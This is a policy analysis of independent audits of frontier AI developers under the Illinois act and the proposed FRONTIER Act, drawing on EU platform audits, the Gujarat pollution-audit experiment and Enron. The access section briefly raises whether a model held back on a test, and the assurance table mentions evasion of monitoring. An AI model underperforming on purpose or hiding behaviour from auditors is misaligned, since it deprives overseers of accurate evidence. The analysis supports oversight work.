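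Reviewers are paired because few firms have both compliance experience and AI expertise. Homewood and colleagues rate the Big Four accounting firms high on experience with compliance reviews and low on AI expertise, and evaluation organizations such as METR the reverse. The Illinois act allows for this, since an auditor qualifies by having experience employing or contracting with frontier safety experts.

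Compared with the options in the table, Illinois is strict in some respects and lenient in others. It requires yearly audits and makes companies publish a redacted copy of the whole report, which is more than the comprehensive option requires. But as in the minimalist option, the audit clause does not delay any release after a bad finding. It also leaves the method to the auditor.

### How sure the auditor is

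Two auditors can reach the same conclusion about a company with very different degrees of confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show readers of an audit report how confident the auditor is.

| Level | Duration | Rough cost | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Differences between paperwork and practice; anything the company hides |
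| 2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Careless safety work; selective reporting of favorable results | Problems in systems the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

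The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, its authors thought that level 1 was achievable and that level 2 would be by the middle of the year. They thought levels 3 and 4 might be ready during 2027 if investment began soon. They describe the cost estimates as highly uncertain. Some of them work for organizations that assess AI systems and could benefit from more demand for audits.

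The Illinois act does not specify how confident the auditor must be. It requires a detailed assessment of the whole company's internal controls, which a level 1 audit could hardly support, because it examines one system and relies mostly on what the company tells the auditor. A level 2 audit seems a better match and would cost about as much as the maximum fine for a first violation.

A higher audit level makes the auditor more certain but doesn't make the standard stricter. For example, a level 4 audit of Developer B could establish almost beyond doubt that the chief scientist considered testing. Brundage and colleagues avoid this problem by having auditors also compare a company with the best practices in its industry, and letting auditors choose their own measures.

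Confidence in an audit's findings also declines over time because companies constantly change their systems. The paper proposes that each finding list the conditions it depends on and expire when those conditions no longer hold. A yearly report under the Illinois act has no expiry date, so a finding from January could still be the latest one in December, after several new models.

### Two tiers in the FRONTIER Act

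The FRONTIER Act would divide developers into two tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. A company would have to exceed a tier's thresholds for both revenue and spending to enter it, and the largest companies would have to meet the requirements of both tiers.

| | Large developers | Very large developers |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over 36 months | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
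| AI spending over 36 months | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Check | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment by an independent verification organization (IVO), in addition to the audit |
| Standard | The company's own framework | Whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk |
| Frequency | Yearly | Ongoing, with a report at least every six months |
| Start | One year after enactment | One year after the government licenses the first IVO able to take on the work |

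The compliance audit closely follows the Illinois clause, including the contents of the report and the undefined phrase "substantially complied." Its scope is narrower, because the auditor checks only whether the company followed its framework, not whether it met the other disclosure duties. If Developer B had earned $3 billion over three years, it would undergo only this audit and would pass, unless federal minimum requirements had forced it to write a better framework. With $6 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, B would also need an adequacy assessment, which it would fail.

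An IVO would assess the framework, the company's governance, and how the company monitors risks and mitigates those it detects. The assessment would include models the company uses only internally. If the IVO concluded that an earlier favorable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to file a new report. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident. This would solve much of the problem of outdated findings.

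### Weighing benefits against a catastrophe

The IVO would have to judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate to ensure that the "anticipated benefits" of a model outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. The most literal way to apply this test is to compare expected values. If *V* is the expected benefit in dollars, *p* the probability of a catastrophe and *L* the loss it would cause, the model passes when *V* is greater than *p* × *L*, which means *p* must be less than *V*/*L*.

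Suppose a model will bring $20 billion in benefits but could cause a catastrophe that would kill a million people. If the assessor values each life at $10 million, the loss is $10 trillion, and the model passes if the probability of the catastrophe is below 0.2 percent. The assessor would need to distinguish a probability of 0.1 percent from one of 0.4 percent for an event that has never happened.

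The benefits are uncertain too. The bill doesn't specify whose benefits count, over what period, or what they should be compared with. For example, a new model adds little benefit if customers could do nearly the same work with last year's model. The developer will usually have the best forecast of the benefits, but it also has an incentive to make that forecast high.

Even with perfect information, the same model could carry a 2 percent chance of killing a million people and still pass the test if it brought $200 billion in benefits. A model certain to cause one $2 billion accident would pass with benefits of $20 billion. Because the test compares totals, a company could leave out a cheap safeguard that would halve the risk, as long as the benefits were already large enough. That omission would be more likely to violate a duty of reasonable care, like the one in California's vetoed SB 1047.

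The bill does not require this arithmetic, and an IVO could give more weight to deaths than to profits. But some weighing is hard to avoid, since a standard that allowed no catastrophic risk could prohibit every frontier model. The test is easiest to apply to clear failures. Safeguards have to be "adequate to ensure" the result, and B cannot show that its safeguards meet this standard for a model it never tested, so an assessor could fail B without estimating any probability. A company like A, with a real test but a debatable threshold, is much harder to judge.

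In practice, IVOs would probably replace the general test with more specific ones. To get a license, an organization would have to submit a plan listing its benchmarks and methods, and the government would have to find them adequate. These plans would contain the actual audit criteria, which could differ between IVOs.

### Who set the criteria for Europe's platform audits

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires yearly audits of open-ended duties. Under the law, the largest online platforms and search engines must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services, such as harm to minors or to public debate. Each company writes its own risk assessment, much as an AI developer writes its own framework, and an independent auditor then checks compliance with the whole law. According to Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*, the first audits, published in late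 2024, covered 19 services and 178 obligations.

The European Commission's rules left auditors to set the audit criteria, using information from the platforms that included the platforms' own benchmarks. Many auditors left the criteria to the companies. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, gives the example of the accounting firm EY's audit of Facebook. EY used the text of the law as its criteria and added "management's definition" of unclear terms where Meta, Facebook's owner, had one. EY's contract with Meta excluded opinions on legal interpretation. The law requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Facebook's definition started at seven violations in a year, which led to a 24-hour block, and EY did not say whether that was strict enough.

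This approach can hide violations. Large platforms must offer users a feed that is not based on profiling. Campaigners complained that this option did not stay switched on in Facebook and Instagram. EY did not mention the problem, and Holznagel thinks this is because EY had never worked out what a genuine choice would require.

Holznagel argues that nobody can assess compliance with a law without deciding what it means. He considers disagreement among auditors useful, much like conflicting rulings from lower courts before a higher court settles the question. The auditors' position is easier to defend than he allows, since the Commission's rules require them to draw on the platforms' benchmarks, and a private firm has no special authority to define "frequently." But if neither the regulator nor the auditor defines it, the result depends on the company's definition.

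The audits at least made these definitions public, so regulators and critics can now dispute them. Illinois audits could reveal similar details if auditors describe how a company interprets words such as "appropriate" in its framework.

### What the first two rounds found

In the first round of audits, 18 of 19 services got negative overall opinions (Van Rietschoten, van Beemdelust and Klein Tank, 2024). The exception was Wikipedia, according to Gjorgjiev (2026). In the second round, a year later, 19 of 23 services got negative opinions, and only the adult site Stripchat got a fully positive one.

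The results for individual obligations are much milder. Companies complied with more than 85 percent of the requirements on average in the first round, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*. KPMG (2026), one of the main auditors, compared the two rounds' conclusions.

| Conclusion | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
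| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

This may be the steady improvement KPMG calls it, but the shares in each round add up to 100 percent, so they apparently leave out the obligations on which auditors declined to reach a conclusion. The second round also included new companies. An Illinois report that found "substantial" compliance could be similarly hard to interpret, because a single phrase cannot convey both how many promises a company broke and how important they were.

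The audit results most relevant to AI concern systemic risk. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviews the opinions in all 19 first-round reports. Most of the auditors' conclusions were positive, some with comments. Auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process and had linked each risk to some mitigation measure. For example, platforms must assess systemic risks before launching a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks. At least three auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this. Albert points out that these auditors avoided saying whether a particular launch should have triggered an assessment, which would have required them to decide what "critical" means.

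An auditor asked to judge adequacy had, in effect, reviewed internal controls. In its report on YouTube, EY went further and declined to express any opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the platform's algorithms.

### How far the auditors disagreed

Solarova and colleagues compared the 2024 audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on a few duties that were the same for all four. EY audited the first three and KPMG audited TikTok.

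One duty is to give users control over the system that recommends content. At YouTube, EY compared recommendations before and after changing the settings. At Facebook and Instagram, it confirmed that the settings existed and were easy to reach. KPMG reported that it could not get enough evidence to tell whether TikTok's settings had worked throughout the year.

Platforms also must not show advertising based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. Meta's auditors accepted the ages that users stated. YouTube's auditors wrote that they had validated its system for telling minors from adults "with reasonable accuracy," but gave no figures.

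TikTok's auditor reached negative conclusions where it admitted the limits of its evidence, while the other platforms got positive conclusions on evidence that was not clearly better. Solarova and colleagues suggest that auditors may be rewarding confident claims over candor. Four reports, three of them from the same firm, are too few to establish that, and the researchers saw only the public versions, so the missing figures may be in confidential annexes. The comparison does show that one firm can test the same duty differently at different clients, which makes it hard to compare companies by their audit results.

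The sharpest disagreement was over X, formerly Twitter. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG advised auditors to withhold conclusions in many cases where the Commission was already investigating a platform, because the Commission might have evidence the auditors had not seen. EY withheld conclusions on 14 provisions at Facebook for this reason. FTI Consulting, which audited X, reached conclusions anyway and was the only auditor to issue negative ones on systemic risk. For instance, X's policy was to leave borderline posts up but show them to fewer people. FTI found that X had treated this policy only as a safeguard and had not considered that it might also create risks.

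X may have complied less than other platforms, as Holznagel concedes. But FTI's report shows that an auditor could reach substantive conclusions under the same open-ended law. X refused to follow the recommendations on systemic risk, and for the second round of audits it hired another firm, BDO, which withheld its conclusions on the duties under investigation.

Illinois auditors could face the same question if the attorney general were investigating a developer. They would have a weaker excuse for silence, because the act requires them to report whether the company has substantially complied, with no exception for matters under investigation. The FRONTIER Act addresses another likely cause of the European auditors' caution, the fear of being sued over a wrong opinion. It would protect IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, which should make it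 easier for them to give a clear opinion but would also give them less reason to be careful.

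## Independence when the company chooses and pays the auditor

After FTI Consulting criticized X's handling of systemic risk, X hired a different firm for its next European audit. X may have had other reasons, but other auditors could easily conclude that they will lose clients if they are strict. Developers in Illinois will have the same freedom to replace their auditors.

### Five parts of independence

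An auditor is independent if its conclusions depend on the evidence and not on its relationship with the client. Five features of that relationship can cause bias, and the Illinois act doesn't fully address any of them.

| Part of independence | How it could bias an audit | What the Illinois act does |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The auditor holds shares in the developer, so a bad report would reduce their value | Bars the developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other |
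| Payment | The developer offers a bonus for a clean report | Bars payment that depends on the results, but sets no minimum fee |
| Selection | The developer replaces a strict auditor with a lenient one | Leaves the choice to the developer every year |
| Other business | The auditor also sells the developer consulting, or audits a procedure that it designed | Has no specific rule |
| Movement of staff | The lead auditor hopes for a job at the developer, or has just left one | Requires the audit report to disclose the staff's conflicts of interest, but forbids none |

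The Illinois act does not define "financial interest." An ordinary audit fee cannot count as one, because the act allows developers to pay their auditors. Shares and loans presumably do count. A $3 million consulting contract might or might not count. The act also calls for an "independent" audit that follows generally accepted auditing standards, and accountants' professional rules limit when firms can audit their own work. A court might apply those rules to AI audits, but an AI testing organization could argue that they bind only accountants.

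India's rules for environmental auditors are more specific. The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) bars an auditor that has ever had a financial interest in the audited project or in the owner's parent company or subsidiaries. It also bars relatives, employees and business partners of the owner, and auditors who would be checking their own earlier work. The Illinois clause mentions only the developer and the auditor, so the act leaves unclear whether an auditor may own shares in the developer's parent company.

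The payment clause would cover a $200,000 bonus for a clean report, but not a developer's decision to pay a critical auditor in full and hire someone else the following year. The developer could also dismiss an auditor after seeing a worrying draft. The audit clause doesn't restrict dismissals, and the developer's duty to publish begins only when it receives the report.

### Why client-paid auditors might become lenient

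The argument against client-paid audits starts from the premise that companies want favorable reports. This is mostly true of reports that the public and the attorney general will read. A board may want to learn about the company's weaknesses, but it can commission a confidential review for that.

The argument also assumes that auditors have room to be lenient. They have a lot when they apply undefined terms such as "material" and "substantially complied," but little when a test record is missing.

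The most disputed premise is that an auditor gains more from keeping a client than it risks by being lenient. Leniency is profitable when *d* × *G* is greater than *p* × *L*, where *G* is the profit the auditor expects from keeping the client, *d* is how much a critical report raises the chance of losing that client, *L* is what the auditor would lose if someone exposed its leniency, and *p* is the probability of exposure.

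Suppose an auditor expects a client to bring in $300,000 in profit a year for five years, so *G* is $1.5 million, and a critical report raises the chance of losing that client by 40 percentage points. Honesty then costs the auditor $600,000 on average. If being caught in a dishonest report would cost it $10 million of other business, honesty is more profitable when the chance of being caught is above 6 percent. For a small firm with only $3 million of other business to lose, the chance would have to be above 20 percent.

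Defenders of client-paid audits reply that *L* is large, because an auditor's reports are worth buying only if people trust them, and a reputation for leniency would destroy that trust. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes a version of this argument for the federal FRONTIER Act. He expects auditors to build track records, and developers to avoid auditors that are known to be slow or incompetent, or that charge more. But a developer in Illinois must buy an audit even if no reader trusts the result, and it can want a fast, competent and cheap auditor without wanting a strict one. Reputation encourages strictness only if someone who values strictness, such as an investor, an insurer or a large customer, influences the choice of auditor.

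The evidence from other industries is mixed. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake, as the argument for leniency predicts. But Duflo and colleagues also found some evidence that pollution auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. They think reputation works better in markets with few auditors, but that recent American history shows it is not enough even there.

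For frontier AI, the chance that a lenient audit is discovered (*p*) is probably low, because it may never be exposed if no catastrophe follows, and outsiders will see only a redacted report. The auditor's loss if it is discovered (*L*) is harder to guess. A large accounting firm has a valuable reputation to protect, while a new AI audit firm might get a third of its income from each of three clients.

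Some psychologists argue that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial even if they try. If this were the only cause of auditors' bias, better incentives would do little to reduce it.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best test of these arguments took place in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required plants with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollution, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator.

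The system already had safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could also decertify auditors for false reports. But auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Plants paid 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

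Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed 233 plants in the new system for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 in the old one. The new system changed four things at once:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
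- **Central payment.** A common fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant in the first year, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- **Re-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Incentive pay.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

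Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ordered surprise re-checks at a sample of plants in the old system, so they could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Independent readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
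| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but re-checks found that 59 percent did. A reading just under the limit was convenient to invent because it showed compliance without looking suspiciously good. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent.

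Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system. This makes it unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest firms. It also counts against the strong psychological view, because the auditors' bias responded to a change in incentives.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* translates into a 28 percent cut in emissions. The reduction was mainly in water pollution, and the estimated effect on air pollution was small and could have been due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the overall reduction. Capping the most extreme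 1 percent of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The worst polluters made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Honest reports probably changed what plants did mainly where a bad report was likely to bring a penalty. The regulator warned of closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases when a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10 percent when the excess was under half the limit.

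### Why the experiment cannot identify the most important change

Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The sample was too small to test each change separately.

Incentive pay may have made auditors' reports more accurate. When accuracy bonuses began at the start of the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at plants in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to plants in the old one. But the researchers did not randomize the start of the bonuses, so something else could have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that re-checks help, since auditors in the old system reported more accurately after a recent re-check of one of their plants.

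Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the package probably depend on each other. Without re-checks, an auditor could keep a higher fee and still invent the readings. With re-checks but no random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still attract clients. Random assignment alone would fail if the fee did not cover the cost of the work. This reasoning is plausible, and it means that a legislature that copied only one part could not count on the measured effect.

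Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide in 2015. Software now chooses the auditor, and the plant pays a fixed fee. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* also reports the random assignment and fixed fee. J-PAL's description of the statewide system doesn't mention the re-checks and accuracy bonuses used in the experiment, so the experiment's results may overstate what the system achieves.

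India's 2025 national rules also call for random assignment, but leave fees to later guidelines. Another clause refers to audits that a project's owner assigns, which seems to conflict with random assignment. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in the rules on authority and transparency could undermine auditors' credibility.

The Gujarat results apply best to the parts of an AI audit that a second person can repeat. A re-checker could confirm whether Developer A ran its 200 questions about biological weapons, or whether two people approved each copy of the model weights. A judgment such as "substantially complied" is harder to re-check because two careful auditors might disagree. For such judgments, an accuracy bonus could reward auditors for guessing what the re-checker would conclude.

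### Financial auditing before and after Enron

Companies still pay their own financial auditors, but under more controls than before. The main changes came after Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron had hidden debts and inflated its profits, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts.

Andersen had several conflicts of interest. In 2000, Enron paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Andersen had also done some of Enron's internal auditing, and former Andersen employees held senior finance jobs at Enron.

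The Enron case counts against the reputation argument. The fees Enron paid were less than 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole had far more to lose than to gain from leniency. It did lose nearly everything, and stopped auditing public companies in 2002. But the partner in charge of the audit depended heavily on Enron. Andersen did not supervise its staff well, and without good supervision, a firm's reputation does not restrain the people who work there.

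The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 addressed most of the five parts of independence. It banned auditors from selling many other services to their audit clients. The lead partner on an audit must now step aside after five years. If someone who worked on the audit becomes the client's chief executive or a senior finance officer, the audit firm usually can't audit that client for a year. A committee of independent directors, not the managers who prepare the accounts, hires the auditor and sets its pay.

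The law also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit body that registers audit firms, inspects their work and can fine them. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted to go further and make companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. The client still chooses and pays the auditor. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

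The board's inspectors still find many weak audits. They found serious deficiencies in 46 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. At the four largest US firms, the figures were 26 and 20 percent. A serious deficiency means the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, not necessarily that the accounts were wrong. The inspectors pick many audits because they look risky, so the rate across all audits is probably lower.

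Tight deadlines and poor training can also produce thin evidence, so the figures don't establish how much client payment is to blame. But weak work can clearly remain common even after a law removes the most obvious conflicts. The figures exist only because someone inspects the auditors, and Illinois has no such inspector. Its penalties apply to developers, not to auditors who do poor work.

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, propose a standing body that would write AI auditing standards and keep updating them, as such bodies do in accounting. They argue that fixed standards would soon go out of date and that many competing ones would confuse people. A board could leave less room for leniency by defining terms such as "material," but auditors would still have a motive to be lenient unless someone also inspected their work. Manheim and colleagues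 also warn that industry can capture the bodies that set standards, which is a serious risk when most of the experts work for a dozen companies.

### The PIP breast implants

A certifier can fail even without proof that it favored its client. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. Under European rules, a manufacturer chose and paid a private certifier to check its quality system, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German firm.

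TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected the company's business records or tested the implants. French authorities discovered the fraud in March 2010. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or examine business records. They had to investigate further only if they had evidence that a product might not meet the requirements. French courts spent years disagreeing over whether TÜV Rheinland was liable.

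Client payment may have helped PIP's fraud go undetected, because a certifier that competes for clients has little reason to do expensive checks that the rules don't require. But PIP deceived its certifier, and a randomly assigned certifier following the same routine might well have missed the fraud too. The EU later required surprise inspections of medical device manufacturers at least once every five years. The Illinois act neither requires nor forbids surprise visits to AI developers. An auditor could ask for them, but a developer that didn't want them could hire a different auditor.

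### Licensing independent verification organizations

The FRONTIER Act would require independent verification organizations (IVOs), but not compliance auditors, to hold a government license. It copies the Illinois clauses on payment and financial interests for the compliance auditors.

The bill would require an applicant to demonstrate its "independence from the artificial intelligence industry." The applicant would have to report its funding sources and how it earns revenue, and audit its own staff and leadership for conflicts of interest. The funding rule would close a gap in Illinois, where an auditor could depend on a donor who owns a large stake in the developer. An IVO would also have to send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not hold back an unfavorable one.

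The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to revoke an IVO's license if a change compromised its independence. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke the license if models the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. This rule would give IVOs a strong reason to report problems, but it could also lead them to recommend every conceivable safeguard so that they could always show that they had given a warning.

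In the earlier formula, losing a license would make *L* very large. The threat would still be weak if *p* stayed low, so the government would need some way to discover lenient assessments before a disaster exposed them. The Under Secretary's power to order extra assessments could help. If a different IVO carried them out at unpredictable times, they would work much like Gujarat's re-checks. Even if the government found a lenient assessment, it might be reluctant to revoke a license if qualified assessors were scarce.

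The independence requirement is hard to interpret because the developer would still choose and pay its IVO. An organization that earned all its revenue from three developers would be independent of the industry only in a narrow sense. Many of the best assessors will have worked for AI companies, and King hopes the bill will attract such people. A rule against hiring them would exclude a lot of expertise, while a waiting period before they assess a former employer would exclude less.

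The bill would also require the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, to report to Congress every year. According to the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, the report would cover the state of the IVO market, the IVOs' independence from the industry, and ways to preserve that independence. It could reveal patterns that no single assessment would show, such as developers repeatedly leaving strict IVOs for lenient ones. The reporting requirement would not give the office power to correct these patterns, so the report's effect would depend on Congress or the Under Secretary.

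### Competing private regulators

Licensing draws on a proposal for "regulatory markets" that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark published in April 2023. As King summarizes it, the government would set the objectives, and licensed private regulators would compete to find the best ways to meet them. Fathom, an advocacy group that supports the FRONTIER Act, argues that this competition would let methods improve without waiting for new legislation.

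One good argument for letting private assessors choose their methods is that two IVOs might test for biological risks in different ways, and others could copy the better test. But developers are the IVOs' customers, so an IVO could win business with either a better test or an easier one. Competition would reward the better test only if the government could tell it from the easier one.

Fathom wants independent verification organizations (IVOs) to be accountable for real-world outcomes. That would work well for common harms such as fraud, if regulators could count the frauds committed with each company's models and compare the IVOs that had approved them. Catastrophes are too rare for this, and even common failures can take years to appear, as they did in New Zealand's leaky buildings. A market for AI assessors would therefore need other measures of quality, such as repeated assessments or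 planted errors that a competent IVO should find.

### Assignment by the regulator and pooled fees

If a regulator assigned auditors, a developer could no longer replace a strict one, and auditors would gain nothing from a reputation for leniency. Assignment is the most direct remedy for the problem of companies choosing their own auditors, but it would be harder to apply to AI developers than to textile plants.

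Suppose Illinois had twelve large developers and six qualified auditors. If each auditor had consulting contracts with four developers, an average of four auditors would be eligible for each audit. One of those might lack experience with biological risks, and another might not have secure enough facilities, so a purely random draw could produce a poor match. The auditor would also need months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year for complex clients. A three-year term would let the auditor use that knowledge for longer, though it would also give the auditor and the developer's staff more time to become friendly.

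Developers could reasonably object to showing their most sensitive secrets to a firm they did not choose. A law could let them reject one candidate without giving a reason, and any other with a proven conflict of interest. They might also fear that an official would assign hostile auditors to companies that are out of political favor. This is less likely if auditors are chosen at random from an approved list, provided that the official cannot freely change the list.

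If developers paid fees into a shared fund, they would no longer pay their auditors directly. If a moderately thorough audit costs $1 million, the twelve developers would pay a total of $12 million a year into the fund. Illinois already requires large developers to pay the state a fee when they file a yearly disclosure statement, so it could collect the money in a similar way. The fee would have to cover the full cost of an audit, and someone would have to adjust it for a developer with unusually complex systems.

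A pool would achieve little if developers still chose their auditors, because an auditor would depend on the developer to select it even if the pool paid the fee. Assigning auditors without a pool would work better, since the developer could pay a fixed fee but could not withhold it or switch auditors. Gujarat's statewide system seems to work this way.

### Choices that can stay with the company

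A law can give developers some say over their audits without defeating the purpose of an outside check. Which choices it can safely leave to them depends on what other controls are in place.

| Matter | What the company could decide | What the law or a regulator would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Which licensed auditor to hire, if someone else re-checks the work; otherwise, only which candidates to object to | Who qualifies, how long an appointment lasts, and when a company may end it |
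| Fees | Whether to buy more work than the law requires | A minimum that covers a proper audit, and payment in full whatever the result |
| Other business | Which consultants to hire | How long a consultant must wait before auditing the company |
| Staff | Whether to hire former auditors | How long they must wait, and which jobs the rule covers |
| Re-checks | Nothing about who does them, when, or on what subject | All of these |

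Financial auditing suggests that an auditor can be independent even if the company has some role in choosing it, as long as managers do not control the choice and an outside body inspects the auditors. Illinois law requires neither. Requiring independent directors to hire the auditor would be a modest improvement, but directors also have reasons to prefer a report that does not delay a profitable release.

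Re-checks are the most important control for a law to require rather than leave to the company, because they make a lenient audit more likely to be exposed however the auditor is chosen. They would also cost little compared with the audits. Re-checking a fifth of the work in twelve $1 million audits might cost around $2.4 million a year, if repeating the work cost as much as doing it the first time.

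## What auditors can see and what testing can show

Even an auditor with no reason to be lenient can judge only the evidence it sees, and an AI company holds nearly all the evidence about itself. Depending on the question, an auditor may need access to documents, staff, a model's outputs, or its internals and training records.

### Four kinds of access

| Access | What the auditor gets | Question it helps most to answer | Example at Developer A |
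|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Test records, policies, approval logs, incident reports | Did the company do what it promised? | Whether A ran its 200 questions about biological weapons before the release |
| Staff | Interviews, demonstrations, seats in meetings | Do the internal controls work in practice? | Whether the test's graders answer to the manager who wants to launch |
| Model outputs | The chance to question the model and read its answers | What can this model do? | Whether a second run of the 200 questions also gives 55 percent |
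| Internals and training records | The model's weights, its internal activity as it works, versions saved during training, the tasks it trained on | Could the model be hiding something, and did its training reward bad behavior? | Whether the model held back on the test |

An adequacy assessment may need all four, because a safeguard can fail on paper, in the hands of the staff or inside the model.

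Documents are usually the easiest evidence to share, but auditors can do little with a large number of them unless someone explains them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a million documents help an auditor no more than none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people. Staff know things that nobody wrote down, and an auditor can compare their accounts with the official procedures. But staff may choose their words carefully, or move sensitive discussions elsewhere, once an auditor is listening.

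Much of the debate about access to models goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues. They argued that auditors who can only send a model questions and read its answers will miss problems they could find with access to the model's internals or to information about its development.

Practice has changed only partly since then. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators still mostly test models over an online connection before release. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that in early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave evaluators access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, the unedited text a model writes while it works through a problem. Raw reasoning reveals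 more than a final answer, but it may not reflect everything that happens inside the model.

### What the statutes grant

The Illinois act entitles auditors to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the act. The company may impose security protocols to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, national security or public safety. The act's examples are on-site review, confidentiality requirements, and limits on taking notes and on copying, keeping or removing materials.

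"Materials" clearly covers documents, but probably not an interview with a grader or a session with the live model. An auditor could argue that it needs interviews because its report must assess whether senior staff have real power to carry out the framework. The company could reply that the legislature listed only materials. The FRONTIER Act's drafters evidently saw the problem, since they copied much of the clause and added people and systems.

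| | Illinois auditor | FRONTIER Act compliance auditor | FRONTIER Act independent verification organization (IVO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the company open? | Materials | Materials, records, staff, systems and other necessary information | The same |
| How soon? | No rule | "Timely" | "Timely," on request |
| Which security conditions may it set? | Any that protect its secrets, security or public safety | The same as in Illinois | Reasonable ones, "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information |
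| Must the report disclose limits on access? | No, only the nature of the information reviewed | No, only the nature of the information reviewed | Yes, if they are material |

The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* says IVOs will have access "at any time," but the bill gives them only "timely access upon request." The bill uses "at any time" to describe the government's power to order extra assessments. If an IVO asked on Monday morning to watch that afternoon's release meeting, the company could offer the minutes on Friday and call that timely. The summary also omits the bill's best feature for assessors, access to staff and systems. A company that refused an IVO the access it was due could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

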